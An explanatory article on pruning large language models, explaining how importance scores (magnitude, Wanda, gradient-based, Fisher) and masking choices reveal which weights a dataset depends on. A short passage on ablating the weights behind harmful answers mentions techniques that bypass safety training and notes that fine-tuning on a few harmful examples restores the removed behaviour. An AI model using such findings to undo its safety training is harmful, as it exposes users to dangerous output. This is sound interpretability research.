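# Pruning large language models to find the weights a dataset depends on

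## What pruning is and why it can show where a capability sits

Pruning removes part of a trained neural network, most often by setting some of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero. Engineers prune large language models to make them smaller and cheaper to run, and researchers also use pruning to study them. To choose which weights to remove, a pruning method estimates how much each one matters to the model's performance on some set of examples. The estimates therefore also indicate which parts of the model that performance depends on. If the examples are arithmetic problems, the estimates give a rough first map of where in the model its arithmetic sits.

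### The parts of a transformer layer

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most such models are transformers, which are stacks of identically structured layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer adds to those numbers, and what it adds depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The weights are stored in tables called weight matrices. A module is one weight matrix in one layer, such as the query projection of layer 12. In Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, and in models of similar design, each layer has seven modules, four in its attention part and three in its feed-forward part.

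Attention moves information from one token to another. The query, key and value projections each multiply a token's vector by a matrix to produce a new vector. The model then compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better. The output projection converts this average into a vector that the layer can add to the current token's vector. A layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, and each one is called an attention head.

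Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced a case small enough to follow by hand. Their model, trained on Python code, had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. An early feed-forward layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and a later attention head uses it as a key. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and the head uses it as a value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its value.

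The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Its gate and up projections each expand the token's vector into a longer one. The gate result passes through a simple non-linear function and then multiplies the up result entry by entry, which lets some entries through and suppresses others. The down projection brings the vector back to its original length. Matrices like those in the seven modules hold around 99% of a model's parameters, according to Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) prunes only weights in these seven modules.

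An activation is a number that the model computes while processing a particular text, so it changes with the input, while weights stay fixed after training. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text, so a correct token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the entry for a weight is 2, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for all weights at once. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, but pruning takes a weight all the way to zero, so the gradient can only estimate what pruning will do.

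### Pruning as compression

A pruning method produces a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to set to zero. For example, applying the mask 1, 0, 0, 1 to the weights 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −1.2 gives 0.8, 0, 0 and −1.2. The share of zeros, here 50%, is called the sparsity. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes pruning as a standard way to deploy language models on limited hardware, but notes that the zeros make a model faster only if the hardware or software can exploit them.

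Pruning is much older than language models, and so is the hope of learning something from it. At the end of the 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky complained in *Skeletonization* that anyone who looks inside a neural network sees only "a big pile of goo". They proposed measuring the relevance of each unit (an artificial neuron) as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, then removing the least relevant units until a simple skeleton remained. One of their stated purposes was to understand the network, though they also wanted better learning.

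In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied the idea to single parameters. They defined a parameter's saliency as the change in the training objective caused by deleting it, estimated that change mathematically, and deleted the parameters with the lowest values. Their network recognised handwritten digits and had 2,578 free parameters. After they removed about 1,500 of these (roughly 60%) and retrained it, the network performed almost as well as before on both training examples and new ones. When they deleted parameters at random, the results were too poor to fit on the same chart.

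A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, showed this on a nine-weight network that computes "either A or B but not both". Removing the smallest weight left a network that could not solve the problem even with retraining, while removing a different weight and adjusting the others left it with no errors. On three small benchmark problems, their method matched the accuracy of existing networks with between 10% and 38% of the weights. They argued that on one of these problems so few connections remained that one could recover the logical rules behind the data from the network, which might answer the common criticism that neural networks are unintelligible.

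Language models with billions of weights also tolerate heavy pruning, although less uniformly. Sun and colleagues ran 128 passages of web text through Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models and used the activations to rank the weights. Examples used this way are called a calibration dataset. They then set half of the weights in every module to zero, without retraining. The largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 67.03% on seven tests after pruning, compared with 67.08% before. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 59.71% to 56.24%.

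### Redundant for which data?

It would be wrong to conclude that half of a large model is useless. A weight is redundant only relative to the data on which someone checked. Consider a unit with two inputs, adapted from an example by Sun and colleagues. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2.

On texts where x₁ is about 100 and x₂ about 1, w₁ contributes 50 to the output and w₂ only 2, so removing w₂ has little effect on the output even though it is the larger weight. On texts where the inputs are the other way round, only the activations have changed, but w₁ now contributes 0.5 and w₂ contributes 200, so w₂ is the weight to keep.

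Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network to switch its output on whenever inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the exception, with average relevance scores of 1.49 and 0.17. Pruning would therefore remove the exception unit first and leave a network that is right in 15 of the 16 possible cases. There would be no reason to keep that unit for a dataset without the all-off case, but it would be the most important part of the network for a dataset containing only that case.

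Different weights of the same model can therefore be redundant for different datasets, which makes pruning useful for locating a capability. One of two ways to use it is to remove everything a dataset does not need and study what remains. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) pruned Llama 2 separately for each of 174 datasets and treated the remaining weights as essential for that dataset. This removes a large part of the model, and what remains may differ from the original in more than size. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* broke the activations of pruned models down into interpretable features and found that rarely active features survived far better than frequently active ones.

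The opposite procedure is to remove the weights that a dataset depends on most and see what fails. This is a form of ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of a model to see the effect. The procedure usually requires removing far fewer weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The model then complied much less often with harmful requests, even under techniques that normally bypass its safety training, and it kept most of its performance on general tests.

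Neuroscientists reason in the same way from brain damage. After surgeons removed part of the temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, from the patient known as H.M., he could no longer form new memories, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus has a crucial role in acquiring them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the case as among the most famous of the twentieth century. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats brain lesions and ablations in neural networks as the same kind of intervention. However, a researcher who ablates a network can choose the exact cut, undo it and repeat it on an identical copy, which a neurologist studying stroke patients cannot do.

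### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for an ability if the ability fails without it, and sufficient if the part alone supports the ability. The bulb of a torch is necessary for its light but not sufficient, since a bulb on its own gives no light. In a room with two working lamps, either lamp is sufficient for reading, so neither is necessary.

If a pruned model still answers a dataset's questions, the retained weights were sufficient, but other sets of weights could also have been enough. Another experiment by Mozer and Smolensky illustrates this. They gave a network seven features of toy trains and had it learn which trains were heading east. A perfect rule needed only two features, either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. In each of 100 runs, the trimming left one of these two pairs. Someone who saw a single run might well conclude that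 the answer came from the remaining pair, even though the network could have done without either feature in it. A model with several routes to the same answer presents the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

Deleting the weights that a dataset most depends on tests whether those weights are necessary, but not whether they are sufficient. Orgad and colleagues explain that the model collapses if one keeps only the weights they identified and zeroes all the others, because writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, vocabulary and everything else needed to write any answer.

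Even when an experiment correctly shows that a task depends on a component, that component may not be specific to the task. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording tried the lesion method on a microprocessor, a device whose workings engineers know completely. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of several video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Removing certain other transistors stopped only one game, but it would be wrong to call one of these the "Donkey Kong transistor", because they carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to depend on and the others did not.

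A deletion experiment needs a second ability for comparison, because a deletion that ruins arithmetic and everything else hasn't located anything specific to arithmetic. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when damage impairs ability A and spares ability B. They call it a double dissociation when damage somewhere else also impairs B and spares A, which *Methods matter* treats as stronger evidence for a causal link. But the microprocessor result shows that a dissociation can still mislead, since a transistor whose removal stops one game and spares the rest meets the definition.

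Two further cautions concern the damaged system itself. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises the question of whether a brain region still counts as necessary if the symptoms last only until the surviving circuits adapt. The same question applies to language models. When Orgad and colleagues trained their pruned models on a few harmful examples, much of the lost behaviour came back. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) adds that removing a component can put a model into states unlike any that occurred in training. It therefore interprets the resulting errors as a stress test of the model rather than a description of what the component normally does.

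Establishing both properties requires running both tests on the same parts. Gao and colleagues did this for a set of simple Python tasks, including the one with the quotation marks. The model could still do the task when they froze every unit outside the small circuit at its average activation, but it performed much worse when they ablated only the circuit. They had trained these models from the start to have very few non-zero weights, about one in a thousand in the sparsest. In ordinary models of comparable quality, the smallest circuits that could do the tasks were roughly 16 times larger, and Gao and colleagues do not expect their sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

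### A dataset is not a capability

All of these tests use datasets, but people want to learn about capabilities. A set of multiple-choice mathematics problems is meant to test mathematical ability, but a model must also read English and pick a letter to answer them, and it may have seen some of the answers in training. Weights that score high on the dataset may be involved in mathematics, reading, picking a letter or recalling answers. The dataset may also leave out much of mathematics, such as writing proofs, and the weights for those skills will then look redundant.

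In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that models can lose 40% of their layers and keep their scores on MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, even though they get steadily worse at predicting the next token of ordinary text as more layers are removed. They conclude that either the missing layers contributed nothing to language understanding or the benchmark does not measure it. They propose data from stroke patients as an outside standard (several of them have company affiliations, and their method for predicting brain damage from patients' errors is patented). A less drastic possibility is that MMLU measures a part of understanding that does not need those layers. Whichever explanation is right, someone who used MMLU alone to decide which layers to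 prune would have removed some that the model needs for ordinary text.

A partial remedy is to locate the weights with one dataset and test the result on another that someone else compiled for the same ability. Orgad and colleagues scored weights on answers to AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and measured how deleting weights affected answers to HEx-PHI, a separate collection. The drop in harmful answers on HEx-PHI cannot come from the wording of the AdvBench requests, but both collections cover only the kinds of harm their compilers thought to include.

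## How each weight is scored against a dataset

An importance score estimates how much a model's performance on a dataset depends on one weight. The most direct measurement is to zero that weight, run the dataset through the model again and subtract the old loss from the new one. The result is positive if the weight was helping and negative if the model does better without it. However, *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) points out that this takes one pass over the dataset for every weight, plus one for the intact model. At one pass per second, measuring all 6.74 billion weights in LLaMA-7B would take more than 200 years, so all practical scores are estimates.

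### Magnitude

The simplest estimate of a weight's importance is its absolute value, |w|. It uses no data, so it ranks weights the same way for arithmetic problems as for poetry and cannot identify the weights that a particular dataset depends on. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline for other scores.

Scoring weights by magnitude works badly even when the goal is only to compress a language model. Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, removed about 20% of LLaMA-7B in whole structures such as attention heads. The intact model averaged 63.25% on seven multiple-choice tests. The average fell to 52.69% when they chose the structures at random, and to 42.65% when they chose the ones with the smallest weights.

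Magnitude is a flawed score partly because it ignores the size of the inputs, as with the two-input unit described earlier. Lee and colleagues add that design choices such as normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network, also change the scale of the weights.

### Wanda: the weight times the size of its input

Sun and colleagues took the inputs into account with a score they named Wanda, short for "weights and activations". For the weight W_ij, which connects input j of a module to output i, the score is

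S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖.

The norm ‖X_j‖ measures the overall size of input j on the calibration dataset. It is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all tokens. For example, if the dataset has only two tokens and the input is 3 at one and 4 at the other, the norm is 5.

Suppose that three weights feed the same output, and that one of them has to go. The table gives their scores on two datasets.

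| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | |
| Magnitude | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Weight 2 |
| Input norm on dataset A | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | |
| Wanda score on dataset A | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Weight 1 |
| Input norm on dataset B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | |
| Wanda score on dataset B | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Weight 2 |

Magnitude pruning removes weight 2 for both datasets. Wanda also removes weight 2 for dataset B, but for dataset A it removes weight 1, the largest of the three, because that weight's input is almost zero there.

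The Wanda score measures exactly how much zeroing a weight changes the output of its own module. Each output is a sum of weights times inputs, so zeroing one weight changes the output at each token by that weight times its input. The score is the square root of the sum of these squared changes over all tokens.

Inputs in large language models differ enough in size to matter when scoring weights. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few entries of the tokens' vectors are about 100 times larger than the rest. They measured the benefit of accounting for input size using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of 5.68 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Removing half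 of its weights raised this to 17.29 when the weights were chosen by magnitude and to 7.26 when they were chosen by Wanda.

Wanda also takes little compute, because it needs only a forward pass. An earlier method, SparseGPT, also accounts for how the inputs vary together and adjusts the remaining weights. It reached a perplexity of 7.22, but took 203 seconds to compute its scores for LLaMA-7B, compared with about half a second for Wanda. Even with a single calibration passage instead of 128, Wanda gave a perplexity of 7.66. This suggests that a small dataset is enough to estimate the norms, although two pruned models can have similar perplexities even if they kept different weights.

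All weights applied to the same input share the same norm, so Wanda ranks them by size alone, whatever the dataset. This limits its use for locating capabilities, because it can't show that a task uses some of an input's connections and not others. When Sun and colleagues compared each weight only with others applied to the same input, Wanda, magnitude and the SparseGPT score all produced the same pruned model, with a perplexity of 8.86. Magnitude's much worse perplexity of 17.29 therefore comes partly from comparing weights whose inputs differ in scale.

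Wanda also scores a weight by its effect on the module's output, regardless of whether later parts of the model use that output. For example, if the feed-forward gate is close to zero for some entry, a weight in the up projection can change that entry a lot without affecting the model's answer, and Wanda will still give the weight a high score.

### The first-order score: weight times gradient

A score based on the loss avoids this problem, since it takes into account everything between the weight and the answer. It comes from the Taylor expansion, a standard way to predict a function's value at one point from its slope and curvature at another. Let L(w) be the loss as a function of one weight, with all the others fixed. Let g be its gradient and h its second derivative, which tells how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. If the weight changes by d, then

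L(w + d) = L(w) + g·d + ½·h·d² + further terms in d³ and higher.

Zeroing the weight means changing it by d = −w. Putting this in and dropping the further terms gives

L(0) − L(w) ≈ −g·w + ½·h·w².

The simplest version keeps only −g·w. SNIP, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses its absolute value, |g·w|. To derive this score, they multiplied each weight by a switch c, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. Flipping each switch in turn would be too slow, so they computed how fast the loss changes as a switch starts to move away from 1. By the chain rule, this rate is g·w, so the score takes little more computation than the gradient. SNIP then divides each score by the sum of all scores, which doesn't affect the ranking.

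SNIP discards the sign of g·w, which indicates whether removing a weight would raise or lower the loss. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of +0.4, increasing the weight raises the loss, so setting it to zero lowers the loss by about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the gradient is −0.4, setting the weight to zero raises the loss by about 0.2. The weight works against the correct answer in the first case and supports it in the second, but its absolute score is 0.2 in both.

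Lee and colleagues ignored the sign because they pruned networks before training them, and training can make use of a connection with a strong effect in either direction. That reason doesn't apply to a finished model whose remaining weights stay as they are. Earlier methods, including that of Mozer and Smolensky, kept the sign because they looked for the parts whose removal would do the least harm.

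Orgad and colleagues went back to signed scores to find the weights behind harmful answers. They computed w·g with the harmful answer as the correct text, so a negative score means that zeroing the weight would make that answer less likely. They considered only weights with negative scores for deletion. To identify and spare the weights that ordinary tasks need, they used absolute scores. This is the cautious choice because it protects any weight with a large effect on those tasks, whether or not the effect is helpful.

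Lee and colleagues showed that SNIP's scores follow the data. They scored a small image network on 100 pictures of a single handwritten digit and looked at which connections to the picture survived pruning. For pictures of zeros, the surviving connections traced the shape of a zero. When they used just one picture of an eight, the connections traced that particular eight. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later used the same score to find the parts of image networks that compute particular features, partly because it works without retraining.

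A high score shows that a weight affects the loss on a dataset, but not that the weight holds something the model learned about it. The network in the digit experiment was untrained and its weights were random, so it could not have stored anything about the digit zero. If a blank pixel enters the network as 0, the gradient of every weight that multiplies it is also 0, so the outline of the digit appears even if the network has learned nothing about digits.

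The first-order score can also miss important weights. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as (w − 1)², and training has brought the weight to exactly 1. The loss is at its minimum, so the gradient and the score are both 0, yet zeroing the weight would raise the loss to 1. Similarly, when a model is almost certain of a correct answer, the loss is close to zero, and so are the gradients of nearly all weights, including those that produced the answer. In a dataset with a few hard questions and many easy ones, the hard questions may therefore determine most of the ranking.

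*TriSP* (2026) notes that LLM-Pruner has to store a gradient for every weight, which takes a lot of memory for large models. Later methods estimate the scores from small matrices added to the model, and one of them can prune LLaMA-65B on a single graphics processor. A more serious problem for using the ranking as a map is that gradients are sensitive to small changes in the weights, which makes the pruning result unstable (*MoreauPruner*, 2024). Two nearly identical copies of a model might then give different maps for the same dataset.

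### The second-order score and the Fisher approximation

Adding the second term, ½·h·w², corrects the score for a weight at its minimum. In the example with (w − 1)², the second derivative h is 2, so the term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which is exactly how much the loss increases when the weight is set to zero.

The second derivatives are hard to compute because the full table of them, the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of weights. Le Cun and colleagues counted 6.5 million entries for their network of 2,600 parameters, so they kept only the diagonal, where each entry describes the effect of changing one weight alone. The Hessian for LLaMA-7B would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ entries. For language models, Ma and colleagues replaced even the diagonal with the Fisher information, which requires only first derivatives. *Towards Extreme Pruning of LLMs with Plug-and-Play Mixed Sparsity* (2025) makes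 the same replacement, because squaring a first derivative takes far less computation than finding a second derivative.

It may seem odd that a squared slope can stand in for a curvature. The reason is that the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. If p is the probability that the model gives to a text, and p″ is its second derivative with respect to the weight, then differentiating −log p twice gives

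h = g² − p″/p.

If we average over all possible texts, weighting each by its probability p under the model, the last term becomes the sum of p″, which is the second derivative of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its second derivative is 0, and the average of h equals the average of g². The texts in a calibration dataset aren't sampled from the model, so for real data the equality is only approximate. The approximation is likely to be worst for texts to which the model assigns low probability.

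With the Fisher approximation, and with averages over the examples, the score in LLM-Pruner becomes

| average of g·w − ½ · average of (g·w)² |,

where g is the gradient on one example at a time. (Ma and colleagues write the second part as a sum over the examples instead of an average.) The second part is therefore built from the same products as the first-order score. The difference lies in squaring them before averaging.

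This matters when a weight helps with some examples and hurts with others. Suppose again that a weight is 0.5, with a gradient of +0.4 on one example and −0.4 on another. The products of weight and gradient are +0.2 and −0.2. They average to 0, so the first-order score is 0, the same as for a weight that affects neither example. Their squares are both 0.04, so the Fisher part is ½ × 0.04 = 0.02. A third option is to average the absolute values of the products, which gives 0.2.

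A score of 0 is appropriate for compression, because zeroing this weight leaves the average loss unchanged to first order. But zeroing it makes one answer better and the other worse, so a search for the weights a dataset uses should include it. The Fisher part and the average of absolute values both find such weights, but neither shows whether a weight mostly helps or mostly hurts.

Researchers disagree about which term of the expansion to keep. Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first, since the average gradient is zero once training has converged. *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (2024) makes the same assumption for models such as LLaMA, and uses Hassibi and Stork's score, ½·w²/[H⁻¹], where [H⁻¹] is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian. Ma and colleagues object that calibration data are not the data on which the model trained, so the gradient isn't zero and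 its term is useful. Their argument seems stronger for locating a capability, because even a gradient that averages zero over all the training data may not be zero on a narrow dataset, such as chemistry questions. Hassibi and Stork's score also assumes that the other weights adjust to compensate for the removal. If they stay fixed, the score tends to underestimate the damage.

The choice between first and second order made little difference to Ma and colleagues' results. On LLaMA-7B with 20% of its weights removed, the first-order score averaged 56.69% and the second-order score 56.82%. On Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA trained further on conversations, the averages were 56.25% and 56.83%. They recommend the first-order score as a competitive option because it takes much less compute.

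The method of combining the scores of many weights into a score for one structure made a bigger difference. The paper tested two methods. One takes the absolute value for each weight and then adds, while the other first adds the signed products within a weight matrix, which lets opposite signs cancel. On LLaMA-7B, taking absolute values first was better (56.69% against 53.25%). On ChatGLM-6B, with only 10% removed, it was far worse, averaging 36.45% against 46.16%. Removing structures at random (45.24%) and scoring them by magnitude (42.43%) also did better than taking absolute values first on that model. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. A score that works on one model may therefore be worse than random removal on another, so a map made with it should come with a test on the model in question.

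### What it means for a weight to be "activated"

Strictly speaking, a weight has no activation, because it stays the same whatever the text. Descriptions of this research still often refer to the parameters that a task activates. Bhandari and colleagues, for instance, write that skill clusters "activate similar modules", although they compared datasets by which weights survived pruning.

"The most activated parameters" can mean the weights with the largest inputs, the weights that contribute most to their module's output (a high Wanda score), or the weights whose removal would change the model's answer most (a high gradient-based score). *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models* (Wang, Dai and Sui, 2024) defines a parameter's activation as the absolute value of the product of the weight and its gradient, which estimates how much the model's output would change without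 that weight. The absolute value is taken for each example before averaging, so positive and negative effects don't cancel.

The definitions can give opposite rankings. At a single token, a weight's gradient is its input times the rate at which the loss changes with the module's output. For example, suppose weights P and Q both equal 1.0 but feed different outputs. P has an input of 3.0 and a rate of 0.01, while Q has an input of 0.5 and a rate of 0.8. P is the more activated weight by Wanda's score (3.0 against 0.5), but Q is by the first-order score (0.4 against 0.03).

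The scoring methods also differ in which part of an example they count. Orgad and colleagues computed the loss only on the model's response, given the prompt, so their scores reflect how the model writes that response. The norm in Wanda normally covers every token, and in a multiple-choice dataset nearly all tokens belong to the questions. Wanda scores on such a dataset will therefore largely reflect how the model reads the questions, and very little of how it chooses an answer.

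Wang and colleagues applied their definition to Llama 2 7B on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HumanEval (programming problems) and MMLU. On all three, few weights in the first of the 32 layers had a large effect. The number grew over layers 2 to 9, and in the deeper layers the effect was again concentrated in a small share of the weights. To test this pattern, they used Wanda to remove half of the model's weights, taking 45% from layers 2 to 17 and 55% from the others. Compared with removing half from each layer, this improved perplexity slightly, from 6.46 to 6.38, and raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 29.30% to 34.38%. However, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 77.73% to 73.05%. The test gives the definition some support but doesn't establish that it captures what each task uses.

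### One score per weight, many weights removed

All the scores above estimate the effect of removing one weight while keeping every other weight. Pruning removes thousands or billions of weights together, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Adding up the effects of removing individual weights can give the wrong total when the weights cancel each other. Suppose two weights, +5 and −5, both read an input of 1 and feed the same output, which should be 0, and the loss is the square of that output. The loss is 0 with both weights in place and 25 with either one removed, so the individual effects add up to 50, but removing both leaves the loss at 0. The diagonal of the Hessian gives the same incorrect total of 50. The missing −50 comes from the off-diagonal entries, which describe how the effect of one weight depends on the other. The first-order score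 is 0 for each weight, which is also wrong because removing either one alone raises the loss. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) accounts for this cancellation by choosing a set of weights for its joint effect, but its selection step remains hard to solve directly for networks of today's size.

Scores can also understate a weight's importance, which is more troublesome when looking for a capability. If two weights each supply a signal that the model needs only once, removing either one alone has no effect, so both score close to zero. A method that removes low-scoring weights may then remove both and lose the capability, while a method that removes high-scoring weights would not find either of them.

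To test when adding scores stops being accurate, Le Cun and colleagues deleted parameters in order of score, lowest first, and compared the loss with the sum of the scores. The two agreed well until they had deleted about 800 parameters, roughly 30% of the network, and then diverged. They attribute this to interactions between weights, which became more important as more weights disappeared, and to the terms that the expansion leaves out, which grew as the deletions reached larger weights. Hassibi and Stork found that neither magnitude nor the diagonal method reliably removed the correct weights from their nine-weight network. Their own method, which uses the full Hessian, did so every time.

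The full table is too large for language models, so researchers approximate it. *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (2022), which prunes an earlier, smaller type of language model, keeps only the interactions within blocks of neighbouring weights. For 100 million weights, blocks of 50 reduce the table from 10¹⁶ numbers to 5 billion, but the method misses interactions between blocks. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) also uses blocks, and removes weights in several rounds, recomputing the scores after each. If one of two interchangeable weights has been removed, the other gets a high score because the model now depends on it.

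These remedies help most when the weights being removed have low scores. Deleting the highest-scoring weights to see what fails without them involves far fewer weights, and so fewer interactions. But each of those deletions is a large change to the model, and the Taylor expansion is accurate only for small changes. The scores may still identify suitable weights, but measuring the damage requires running the model without them.

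## How scores become a pruned model

Scores only rank the weights. To turn the ranking into a mask, which marks the weights to remove, researchers also have to decide which weights to compare with each other, whether to remove them one at a time or in groups, and how many to remove. Each decision affects the resulting map of the weights the dataset depends on, and some settings fix parts of that map regardless of the data.

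### Which weights to compare

A pruning method ranks weights against each other within a set that Sun and colleagues call a comparison group. Wanda treats each row of a weight matrix, which corresponds to one output of the module, as a separate group and removes the same share of weights from every row. The usual alternatives are to rank all the weights in a matrix together, or all the weights in the model.

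Suppose a model has two matrices with two rows each, and pruning must remove half of its eight weights. The table shows which weights remain.

| | Scores | Ranking within rows | Ranking within matrices | Ranking across the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A, row 1 | 9, 8 | 9 | 9, 8 | 9, 8 |
| Matrix A, row 2 | 7, 2 | 7 | none | 7 |
| Matrix B, row 1 | 6, 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Matrix B, row 2 | 4, 1 | 4 | 4 | none |
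| Share of A kept | | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of B kept | | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Ranking within rows or within matrices keeps half of each matrix whatever the dataset, though the dataset can change which weights survive. Only ranking across the model shows that A has more of the high-scoring weights. A study that compares how much of each module survives therefore needs a comparison group that spans modules. Wanda doesn't use one, because Sun and colleagues impose the same sparsity on every module. Its masks can still show which weights within a module survive for a given dataset.

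Ranking weights within narrow groups works better for compression, at least in language models. With half its weights removed by Wanda score, LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of 7.26 when weights are ranked within rows and 7.95 when they are ranked within matrices. For OPT-13B, the figures are 11.42 and 13.54. But in two image classifiers, ranking within matrices worked slightly better. The best comparison group for producing a small, accurate model may therefore be useless for profiling its modules.

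Ranking across the model also requires scores that are comparable between modules. Wanda scores don't meet this requirement, because each one measures a change in its own module's output. Gradient-based scores should be easier to compare, since they all estimate a change in the model's loss. Ma and colleagues tested both kinds of ranking with first-order scores on LLaMA-7B, removing about 20% of the weights. Average accuracy was 56.49% with ranking across the model and 56.69% with ranking within modules. They suspect that the scores differ in scale between layers, which would make them hard to compare. The two methods differed more on individual tests: compared with ranking within modules, ranking across the model raised accuracy on BoolQ from 57.06% to 63.15%, but lowered it on a set of easy science questions from 60.94% to 55.85%.

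*From Local to Global* (2025) normalises the scores of attention heads and feed-forward entries block by block, then ranks them across the whole model. This should make the blocks easier to compare, but it also affects how much of each block survives, so the normalisation partly determines the pruning profile. *Týr-the-Pruner* argues that scoring structures first and ranking them afterwards ignores how they depend on one another. Its method prunes each layer to several levels and searches for the best combination. *Let LLM Tell What to Prune and How Much to Prune* observes that most earlier work sets the share to remove in advance, even though modules may differ in importance.

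### Removing linked groups of weights

Unstructured pruning methods such as Wanda set individual weights to zero, so the matrices keep their original size. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or attention heads, which makes the matrices smaller. LLM-Pruner, a structured method by Ma and colleagues, cut LLaMA-7B from 6.74 to 5.42 billion parameters and shortened a test run from 69 to 59 seconds.

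Removing a row from one matrix affects others. In the feed-forward part, row 5 of the gate projection computes a number that multiplies entry 5 of the up projection's result. Without that row there is no product, so the output of row 5 of the up projection is unused and column 5 of the down projection has no input. The two rows and the column therefore have to be removed together.

LLM-Pruner finds such links automatically by treating the model as a graph of connected neurons. When it removes a neuron, it also removes any neuron whose only input came from it or whose only output went to it. For example, suppose neuron A sends its output only to B, while B receives input from both A and C. Removing B means removing A as well, because A's output has nowhere else to go, but B can stay if A is removed because it still receives input from C. The program starts from one neuron, adds the neurons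 that depend on it, and repeats this for each neuron it adds until it finds no more. The weights collected this way form a group. Running the search from every neuron finds all the groups in the model.

In LLaMA, one type of group is the gate row, up row and down column for a single feed-forward entry. Each layer of LLaMA-7B has 11,008 of these groups. Another type is an attention head's parts of the query, key, value and output projections.

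LLM-Pruner then combines the scores of each group's parts into a single score, ranks the groups by it and removes the lowest. Suppose that the gate, up and down parts of group P score 5, 5 and 5, and those of group Q score 1, 2 and 11. Adding the scores gives 15 for P and 14 for Q, so Q would be removed. Taking the highest score gives 5 for P and 11 for Q, so P would be removed. Ma and colleagues also tried multiplying the scores, which would remove Q, and using only the score of the last part in the order of computation, which would remove P. In their test on LLaMA-7B, the maximum gave the best perplexity on Wikipedia text (62.59, against 66.13 for the sum and 130.00 for the last part), but the last part gave the best accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. They chose the sum as a compromise.

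Keeping the links intact is essential. When Ma and colleagues ignored them and pruned each matrix by its own scores, perplexity was 68,378, compared with 19.09 when they kept the links. Average accuracy on seven tests was 38.32% instead of 56.69%, close to the roughly 36% that guessing would give. Further training didn't repair the model.

Grouping loses detail, though, because a group's score doesn't show which of its weights matter. Removing a feed-forward group also takes the same share of weights from the gate, up and down projections, and removing a head from LLaMA-7B takes the same share from all four attention modules. A profile of seven modules in each of 32 layers therefore has 224 values, but at most 64 can vary independently, one for attention and one for feed-forward in each layer.

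### Block and channel pruning

Ma and colleagues call the removal of heads and feed-forward entries the block strategy. Their channel strategy instead removes entries from the token vector that passes through the whole model. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so removing one entry also removes a column or row from every module in every layer, and part of the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. The channel strategy therefore can't show which layer a dataset depends on.

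Channel pruning also does much more damage than block pruning. With about 20% of LLaMA-7B removed, it averaged 45.38%, about 11 percentage points below the block strategy and worse even than removing heads and feed-forward entries at random. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the first and last layers, which are the most sensitive, because channel pruning has to cut into every layer. The two strategies therefore differ in which layers they prune as well as in the shape of the cut, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

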